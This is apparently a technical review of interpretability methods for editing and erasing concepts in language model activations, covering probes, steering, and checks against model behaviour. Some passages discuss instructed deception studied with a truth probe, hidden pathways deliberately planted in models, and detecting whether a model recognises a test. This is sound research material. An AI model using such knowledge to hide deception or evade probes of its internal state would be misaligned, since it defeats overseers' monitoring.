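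Two methods with the same guarantee can damage a model by very different amounts. *LEACE* compares its method with an earlier one, SAL, by removing part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA-7B. Without an edit, the model's prediction error was 0.69 bits per byte of text. LEACE raised it to 1.73 and SAL to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 for predicting tokens from their overall frequencies alone. Removing random directions left the error at 0.69. A guarantee about the target concept therefore doesn't ensure selectivity, and researchers still need oracle probes or some other check for off-target concepts.

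An edit at one layer changes the activations at all later layers, so a removal fitted to natural activations at those layers may fail. The researchers solved this by working through the model in order and fitting each layer's removal to activations that had already gone through the earlier edits.

The guarantee also doesn't prevent a model's output from depending on the removed concept. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) prove that when a linear classifier for another task runs on the edited activations and has only two options, its predictions can't reveal more about the concept than a linear probe could find directly. But the probes in their proof use a cut-off and output one of two fixed probabilities. Equal averages don't prevent such probes from finding the concept, as the 87.5% rule shows, so LEACE alone doesn't meet the theorem's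 condition.

The output of a linear classifier with more than two options can reveal a concept completely. Suppose singular subjects are split evenly between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and equally many plural subjects are split evenly between (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both groups average (0, 0), so a linear probe trained on cross-entropy does no better than chance at predicting number. But a linear classifier with four options can identify each of the four points, and therefore whether the subject is singular or plural.

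This matters for language models because their last step chooses among thousands of words. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that earlier work, including *Amnesic Probing*, assumed that a linear output layer could not recover a concept after linear removal. Although each word's score is linear, choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step. If the output still changes with the subject's number after a linear removal, the removal wasn't necessarily done badly.

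### Gradient edits as attacks on a probe

FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack were designed to cause classification errors, so researchers need to check whether an edit made with them has changed the encoded number or only the probes' outputs. Training the oracle probe on separate sentences doesn't rule out the second possibility, because an attack on one classifier can also work on another.

The arithmetic is easiest for two linear probes. Let *w* be the weights of the editing probe and *v* those of the oracle probe, with positive weights for plural. FGSM moves each number in the activation by *ε* in the direction of the sign of *wᵢ*. This raises the two logits for plural by:

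- editing probe: *ε* Σ |*wᵢ*|
- oracle probe: *ε* Σ *vᵢ* · sign(*wᵢ*)

Every term in the first sum is positive, so tiny changes to 768 numbers add up to a large effect. The terms in the second sum would mostly cancel if the two probes had unrelated weights, but probes for the same concept, trained on similar text, usually have related weights. If the weights roughly follow a bell curve and the two vectors have equal length, the oracle probe's logit rises by about the cosine between *w* and *v* times the rise in the editing probe's logit.

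Suppose the cosine between the two probes' weight vectors is only 0.5 and both logits start at −4. An attack that raises the editing probe's logit by 12 still raises the oracle probe's by about 6, to 2, which gives "plural" a probability of 0.88. The same reasoning applies to MLP probes for small steps, with gradients in place of weights.

The probes may overlap because both have learned how BERT encodes the subject's number. In that case, the attack has changed that encoding, and the oracle probe correctly detects the change. But both probes may instead use some other feature that accompanies plural subjects in Wikipedia. The attack would then change that feature, and both probes would output "plural" while BERT's encoding of the subject's number stayed the same.

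One way to investigate is to use another type of oracle probe. When Canby and colleagues used linear oracle probes instead of MLPs, the attacks scored about the same, so the attacks' success doesn't depend on a peculiarity of MLPs. But both types of probe were trained on the same Wikipedia sentences.

An oracle probe trained on fiction or news would provide a stronger test. If it read natural Wikipedia activations as accurately as the original probe but gave the attacks much lower completeness, the attacks would probably depend on something specific to the training source. Researchers could also attack several editing probes at once and check whether the oracle probe's reading changes more reliably, since features used by only some of the editing probes would contribute less to the edit.

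The model's own behaviour is further evidence. Strong attacks reduced BERT's accuracy on verbs almost to zero, so they must have changed something BERT uses. This evidence isn't conclusive either, because BERT's remaining computation is itself a classifier trained on text, and an attack can transfer to it too.

### How far edited activations lie from natural ones

Edits can easily produce activations that no input would, even when each number in them comes from a natural activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simple geometric example. Suppose natural activations have two numbers and fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre.

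Grant and colleagues then examined three common kinds of edit in language models: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and swapping a learned component between two inputs. For each, they measured the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. This distance was greater between edited and natural activations than among natural activations. They add that this doesn't make the edits invalid.

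Edits that stop halfway between two values may produce especially unnatural activations. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies a model that predicts numbers, and moves its activations in a straight line from those for a bell curve centred on 300 towards those for one centred on 700. When the predicted average reaches 500, the predictions are spread too widely, because the natural activations lie along a curve and the straight line leaves it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result for questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Steering along a curve fitted to natural activations gave more natural outputs than steering in a straight line. If grammatical number has a comparable geometry, an edit that removes it by moving the activation to the midpoint between singular and plural could also take the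 activation outside the natural region.

Other edits stay much closer to the original activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) checked its steering, patching and noise edits on the model Gemma 3. The cosine between each edited activation and the original was above 0.99, and their lengths differed by at most 10%. The paper concludes that the edits stayed well within the natural range. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the cosine was between 0.997 and 1.000 for 90% of pairs of natural activations. An edit with a cosine of 0.992 would meet the 0.99 threshold but fall outside that range. Even activations from different trials have nearly the same direction, presumably because they share a large common component. Subtracting the average activation first would make the test much more sensitive.

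For a counterfactual edit, Grant and colleagues average natural activations that have all the values the edit is meant to produce. If the edit makes the subject of "The boy with the keys" plural, these would come from sentences in which both nouns are plural. Researchers can then compare the edited activation with that average. If it is much further away than natural activations of the same kind are, the oracle probe is being used outside the region where anyone has measured its accuracy. Researchers could then move the activation to the nearest natural region and score it again. If completeness falls sharply, the original score depended on the unnatural part of the edit.

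The model may also undo part of an edit. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that successive layers pull a disturbed activation back towards natural ones, and that steering works by moving the activation far enough to reach a different region of natural activations. If so, an oracle probe at the edited layer could detect a change that later layers reverse. To check for this, future work could edit an early layer and run oracle probes on later ones, as Canby and colleagues suggest. Those probes would also detect grammatical number that the model has copied back from other token positions.

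### When a natural-looking edit works for the wrong reason

An edit can produce the expected output by activating parts of the model that normal text leaves inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which this happens. Its activations have four numbers, and it outputs class A if any of three units is active. Adding the average difference between classes turns the class-B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network then outputs class A, but only because the third unit is active, which never happens for natural examples of either class.

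When they move the edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations, the network no longer outputs class A. They take this to confirm that the unnatural part of the edit caused the change. But the nearest mixture is halfway between the two natural class-A activations, and the network doesn't assign that midpoint to class A. Averages of natural activations aren't necessarily natural, which is a drawback of using them as a reference.

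Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural activations can reveal such cases in real language models. They added hidden pathways to GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. These pathways had no effect on any test prompt, but some edits activated them. They switched the pathways off to see which successful edits depended on them. The two tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing between "he" and "she".

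The distance from an edited activation to the nearest natural activation was a poor indicator of whether the edit worked through a hidden pathway. Its AUROC for identifying such edits was between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and between 0.20 and 0.62 on the agreement task, where guessing would give 0.5. On the pronoun task, edits that worked through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit can change the model's decision through a hidden pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger edit.

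Distance can help researchers judge whether an edited activation resembles the probe's training data, but a short distance doesn't show that the model is using its normal mechanism. To check this, Liu and Chen propose a test on the later layers. They record the range of each neuron's activity on natural prompts that lead to the same output, then rerun the edited model with every later neuron held within its range. If the model's preference for the new answer largely disappears, the edit depended on activity outside those ranges.

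This test detected the hidden pathways well when they pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Comparing whole activation patterns with similar natural ones raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most of these cases, but it remained at chance for pronouns on Qwen.

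In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful edits of the standard kinds depended on neurons outside their usual range, so this form of the problem seems rare. But the measure caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which each neuron was within its usual range and only the combination of values was unusual.

The risk was greater when Liu and Chen used gradient descent to find edits that produced the desired output. On pronouns, 81% to 100% of these edits' successes came mainly from hidden pathways that pushed neurons out of range. On agreement, the share was at most 7% for GPT-2 but 47% to 76% for Qwen. Liu and Chen did not test AlterRep or attacks on a probe. Such attacks target the probe's output rather than the model's, so they should be less likely to find these pathways. HDMI targets the model's output, so it could have the same problem at earlier layers. At the final layer,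 little computation remains for it to exploit.

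## Checking a probe's verdict against evidence from inputs and outputs

All the oracle probes in an experiment are usually trained on the same labelled text, so one flaw in that text can cause errors in all of them. Researchers can also gather evidence without a trained probe, either by changing the input sentence and seeing which activation the model computes, or by running the edited model to the end and looking at its answer.

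### Comparing an edit with a real plural subject

To make the subject of "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door" plural, a researcher can edit the activation at the gap. But it is also possible to write "The boys with the keys [MASK] the door" and run BERT again. Call the original activation *h*, the edited one *h′* and the one from the rewritten sentence *h\**. The simplest comparison is the share of the distance between *h* and *h\** that the edit covers:

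1 − |*h′* − *h\**| / |*h* − *h\**|

This is 0 for an edit that does nothing and 1 for an edit that reproduces *h\** exactly.

A perfect edit can score badly, even lower than one that fails completely, because "boys" and "boy" differ in more than number. Suppose *h* and *h\** are 3 units apart along the directions that encode number and 4 units apart along unrelated directions at right angles to the first, so the total distance is 5. An edit that changes only the number ends 4 units from *h\** and scores 0.2. An edit that changes everything except the number ends 3 units from *h\** and scores 0.4.

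Averaging the difference *h\** − *h* over hundreds of nouns cancels much of what is peculiar to each noun and leaves roughly the shift that a plural subject causes. The edit should move the activation in a similar direction. The pairs have an advantage over ordinary training data because "keys" is the same in both sentences of a pair, so its number can't affect the average through a correlation with the subject's number.

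Applying the oracle probes to *h\** also shows what scores a real change would get. Suppose the probe for the number of "keys" gives plural a probability of 0.80 on *h* and 0.70 on *h\**. By the usual formula, the rewritten sentence has a selectivity of 1 − 0.10/0.80, or about 0.88. An edit that also scores 0.88 has changed this probability no more than a real plural subject does. As with rewrites that test a probe, the comparison doesn't show whether BERT or the probe caused the change.

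BERT may still encode the rewritten subject as singular, so it's safer to use pairs in which BERT prefers the correct verb both times.

### RAVEL and swaps between inputs

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark on swaps between inputs. It covers 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations, each with four to six attributes. For a city, these are its country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. A test of whether some part of the activation encodes the continent goes as follows:

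1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and save the activation at the last token of "Tokyo".
2. Run it on "Paris is in the continent of". At the last token of "Paris", replace the part that supposedly encodes the continent with the same part of the Tokyo activation.
3. Let the model finish. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia".
4. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French".

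The Cause score is the share of answers that change to the new value when they should. The Iso score is the share of answers about other attributes that stay correct. The Disentangle score is the ordinary average of the two. Cause and Iso correspond to completeness and selectivity, but are computed from the model's answers.

Huang and colleagues tested eight methods on Llama2-7B, with these Disentangle scores for six of them:

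| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal component analysis | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The adversarial probe finds its directions the same way RLACE does. DAS makes swaps during training and adjusts its directions until the model gives the new answer, rather than looking for directions from which a classifier can read the attribute. Huang and colleagues' multi-task version also trains the directions to leave the other answers unchanged.

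These scores look less impressive when compared with an edit that does nothing. The benchmark mostly uses prompts that the model answers correctly, so such an edit should score about 0% on Cause and 100% on Iso, averaging 50%. Among the methods in the table, only the two versions of DAS clearly beat that. A harmonic mean would have given the do-nothing edit a score of 0. Multi-task DAS also had the advantage of being trained on what the benchmark measures, though it was tested on cities or prompts that it hadn't seen.

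All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, while language and continent could be separated. The methods have different training objectives, so the difficulty probably lies in how Llama2-7B stores these facts. The difficulty also varied by layer. For the country directions that multi-task DAS found, Iso rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. An edit with low selectivity may therefore be about as good as its layer allows.

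RAVEL's scoring is debatable for attributes that depend on each other. If an edit changes Paris's country from France to Japan, RAVEL counts it as an error when the continent changes too, so a model that inferred the continent from the country would lose points.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that a study of GPT-2 small by Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) found that sparse autoencoders separate factual attributes poorly. It also cites *SAEBench* (2025), in which better scores on the usual unsupervised measures didn't reliably mean better performance on practical interpretability tasks.

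### When nobody can write the pair

RAVEL's training pairs can differ in more than one property. Replacing Paris with Tokyo, for example, changes all six attributes at once. Canby and colleagues therefore overstate what RAVEL requires when they contrast it with their own approach, saying that swapping methods need training pairs that are identical except for one property, while probes need only labels. But a clean comparison of *h′* with *h\** does need a close pair, and in several situations such a pair is hard or impossible to write.

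Removals and changes to a word's part of speech have no obvious partner sentence. Longer words may split into a different number of tokens, so positions in the two sentences no longer line up.

The hardest concepts to check are those that describe the model's own state, such as whether it believes a statement or recognises a test, because no word in the prompt sets their value. A researcher can tell a model to lie, but the instruction changes the text as well as whatever the model represents about lying, and nobody has an independent label for the change in representation. Researchers therefore have to rely more on probes and outputs for these concepts, which are often the ones that matter most for safety.

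### Why a changed answer doesn't show a clean edit

A switch from "locks" to "lock" may mean only that the edit damaged the activation, as the unselective attacks on BERT did.

Elazar and colleagues measured how much of a change in behaviour comes from damage alone. For each property that they removed with INLP, they also removed the same number of random directions from BERT's final layer. This is how often BERT then predicted the right word, when it could see the words it was predicting:

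| Property removed | Directions | No edit | INLP | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine parts of speech | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Types of name | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Phrase starts | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Removing grammatical relations, such as subject and object, has the largest effect but gives some of the weakest evidence. INLP removed 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much harm. The two results differ by only about 5 points, compared with 44 for fine parts of speech. When the words were masked, INLP used 820 directions for grammatical relations, more than the activation has, and both kinds of removal left accuracy at 4.67%.

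Elazar and colleagues' other control, which gives the removed label back, supports this. With the words visible, it restored accuracy to 92.7% for fine parts of speech but only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so INLP must have removed other information too. They acknowledge this but still conclude that grammatical relations are important for word prediction. Their evidence is much stronger for coarse and fine parts of speech.

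Word probabilities help in judging a counterfactual edit. Suppose "locks" had a probability of 0.30 and "lock" 0.01 before the edit, and afterwards they have 0.001 and 0.002. By the usual test the answer has switched to "lock", but BERT now gives both words very low probabilities, which suggests that the edit did damage.

Pooling different types of test item can make an effect appear where there is none. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), steering along a probe's direction seemed to raise a model's error rate from 5.3% to as much as 30.3%. But when three types of item were measured separately, their error rates stayed at about 0%, 0% and 94% at every steering strength, and steering along random directions had just as much effect.

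### Why an unchanged answer doesn't show a failed edit

If BERT still predicts "locks", the edit may still have changed how the activations at the gap encode the subject's number, because BERT may not use that information there. Elazar and colleagues suggest, for example, that BERT may have finished using information about phrase boundaries before the final layer.

An edit can also come too early. Suppose a researcher edits the activation at the gap after layer 6. The activation at "boy" still encodes a singular subject, and in layers 7 to 12, attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) can bring information from every other position to the gap. These layers may therefore copy "singular" back to the gap.

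For reference, the researcher can replace the activation at the gap in the "boy" sentence, after layer 6, with the whole natural activation from the "boys" sentence. If BERT still predicts "locks", even a real plural activation can't change the verb from that position, so it would be unfair to expect an edit to do so. The researcher could then edit "boy" as well as the gap, or choose a later layer.

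Researchers can check whether the old value comes back by running probes on later layers. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) has a suitable design. It changes what one layer encodes about the sequence so far, then applies probes trained only on unedited activations at least two layers later. It scores the probes' readings against what the edited state implies for the next token and against what the original state implied. In the running example, a probe at layer 10 that reads "singular" after a successful edit at layer 6 would suggest that the old value had come back.

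The effect of an edit also depends on its layer and direction, in ways that a probe's accuracy doesn't predict. Wu (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied models that process text, sound and images. Steering an emotion at the layer where a probe read it best was about 26 times weaker than steering in the most effective layers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that best detected the concept was not the best one for steering. Directions closer to the difference between average activations worked better for steering.

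Sometimes the edit does affect the output, but not enough to change the answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, give an extreme example of information that affects a model's output scores without changing its answers. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters to verify 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and it answered "YES" to every one. Linear probes read the correct verdict at 0.96. The model's preference for "YES" over "NO" was also usually stronger for valid conclusions (AUROC 0.89), but it was never weak enough for the model to answer "NO". Because counting only answers would miss such a difference, researchers should record how far an edit moves the scores for "lock" and "locks", as well as which is higher.

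The choice of output also matters. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studied models that reason in writing before they answer. In an exploratory test, swapping part of the activation often changed which candidate answer the model mentioned next. But the eventual answer, which is what a reader would care about, changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap.

### Combining the probes' verdict with the model's behaviour

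With an oracle probe and an output to compare, four results are possible for a counterfactual edit:

| Oracle probes | Model's answer | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and selective | Changes as predicted | The model uses the concept; or the edit pushed the answer directly or changed a concept nobody listed |
| Complete and selective | Doesn't change | The model doesn't use the concept there; or later layers recovered it; or the edit fooled the probe |
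| Incomplete or unselective | Changes | The edit did damage or changed another concept; or it changed the target in a form the probe misses |
| Incomplete or unselective | Doesn't change | The edit was too weak or missed the target; or the model doesn't use the concept |

If the probes and the behaviour both show the edit's intended effect, and random edits of the same size don't have the same effect, this is the best evidence that the model uses the concept. It isn't proof, because alternative explanations still need their own tests. The study of logical rules below shows that a false success can look convincing.

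If a clean edit doesn't change the model's answer, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept. The evidence is stronger if swapping in a whole natural activation at the same position does change the answer, because then something at that position affects the verb. If the probe's output is "plural" after the edit but the verb stays singular, either BERT uses something else in the activation or the edit changed the probe's output without changing BERT's own encoding. An oracle probe trained on different text can help distinguish these two explanations.

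If the probes indicate a poor edit but the answer changes, researchers can't yet draw any conclusion about the target concept. The probe may be right and the edit may have only damaged the model, but the edited activation may also lie outside the region where the probe is accurate. Applying the same probe to *h\** will show whether it detects a real plural subject in that sentence.

If the edit changes neither the probes' outputs nor the model's answer, we learn almost nothing about the model. The sensible next step is to try a stronger edit or a different layer.

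### A truth probe that moves without the answer

Tiwari and colleagues studied cases where a probe's reading differs from the model's answer. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and used an existing truth probe that separated true from false statements at layer 20 with an AUROC of 0.98. A sparse autoencoder split each activation into 16,384 features. The team ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each feature.

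The rankings had little in common. Of the 200 top features in each, only 22 appeared in both. Tiwari and colleagues then removed small sets of features and let the model finish. These are averages over five runs, with 16 features in every set:

| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
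| Best match for the probe's weights | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest model sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features that best matched the probe moved its score more than three times as far as removing the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. It also removed more of the activation (13.9% of its length compared with 5.7%), so the size of the edit doesn't explain why fewer answers flipped. A researcher who judged these two edits by the probe alone would have chosen the less effective one.

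The separation isn't as sharp as the paper sometimes suggests. The set of features that moved the probe most also flipped the most answers. That set takes account of how strongly each feature is active, while the match with the probe's weights does not. This matters because a feature that is hardly active contributes little to either the probe or the model. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the probe detects something that Gemma uses. When the team chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, features high in both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers and those specific to the probe flipped 8.5%, a much smaller gap.

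The team also didn't use a separate oracle probe. They chose features that matched a probe, then measured how much removing them shifted that same probe's score, so a large shift was almost guaranteed. A second probe, trained on other statements, could have shown whether removing the features erased information about truth or only affected the first probe's score.

In one test on 800 statements, removing 16 features that were high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. The consistent direction of these changes could mean that the features control the answer, as Tiwari and colleagues infer, or only that the edit made the word "False" more likely. Their check that the model still answers "True" or "False" can't rule out the second explanation.

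### An edit that only pushes one answer

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, tested for this problem. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to classify whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. It always answered "entailment", even for "Alice is married to Bob" followed by "Alice is married to Alice". In a set of 16,384 items, it missed all 4,957 contradictions.

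Yuan and Vlachos built a steering vector from the average difference between activations on items the model got right and items it got wrong, and added it at layer 13 of 16. Applying it only to the contradictions raised accuracy on them to 100%.

Then they added the same vector to 500 items on which entailment was the correct answer. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, with the model wrongly labelling 298 items as contradictions. If the edit had taught the model to recognise contradictions, accuracy on these items should not have fallen. In a similar test on ordinary English sentences from MNLI, an established dataset, accuracy fell from at least 95% to 35.4%.

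Two further controls support their reading that the vector pushes the model towards a label. In the first, which used three other reasoning tasks with only 100 items each, adding a constant to the label's output score gave the same accuracy as steering. The model writes out its reasoning before it gives a label, and the second control steered these two stages separately. Steering only at the label reproduced the full "repair", while steering only during the reasoning repaired nothing.

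The paper's claim that no steering strength avoids the harm is doubtful. In its table, unrestricted steering at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0 gives 100% accuracy on the full set, contradictions and entailments together. Accuracy falls to 68.3% only at 1.5, the strength the paper used. But the text describes the weaker settings as too weak to help or already harmful, so either the table or the text is wrong. If the text is wrong, weaker steering did repair the answers without the harm, and the result mainly shows that steering too strongly is harmful.

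An oracle probe might not have detected the false repair. A late-layer probe for "contradiction" could read the label the model is about to output, just as a probe for the subject's number may read the upcoming verb. The edit would then look complete.

Grammar allows a test similar to asking about the language of Paris after changing its continent. In "The boy with the key that [MASK] on the table", the missing verb agrees with "key", so BERT should give "is" a higher probability than "are". An edit that makes only "boy" plural should not change this. If "are" becomes more likely than "is", the edit has probably either raised the probability of plural verbs in general or made "key" plural as well.

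### In what order to run the checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that could make the others pointless. For an edit to BERT after layer 6 of 12, the order and rough costs would be:

1. **Swap in a real activation.** Run the "boys" sentence, put its activation at the gap in the "boy" sentence, and run the last six layers. This takes one and a half runs of BERT per pair, beyond the original run. Writing the pairs is nearly free for grammatical number but can be the largest expense for concepts that need human writers or judges. If the verb doesn't change, choose another position or layer before comparing edits.
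2. **Read the edited and the real activation with the oracle probes.** Once the probes exist, this costs almost nothing, because they are tiny compared with BERT.
3. **Let the edited model finish, with random edits for comparison.** Each edit needs half a run. With 20 random directions, the total is ten and a half runs per sentence.
4. **Test sentences in which the answer should stay the same.** The computing cost is small, and Yuan and Vlachos call their version lightweight. The work lies in finding sentences that the model already handles well and that use the same possible answers.
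5. **Train probes for the later layers.** This is worth doing mainly when an edit looks clean but the answer doesn't change. Repeating the search of Canby and colleagues for two concepts at layers 7 to 12 would mean training 36 × 2 × 6 = 432 classifiers, though a smaller search would probably do.
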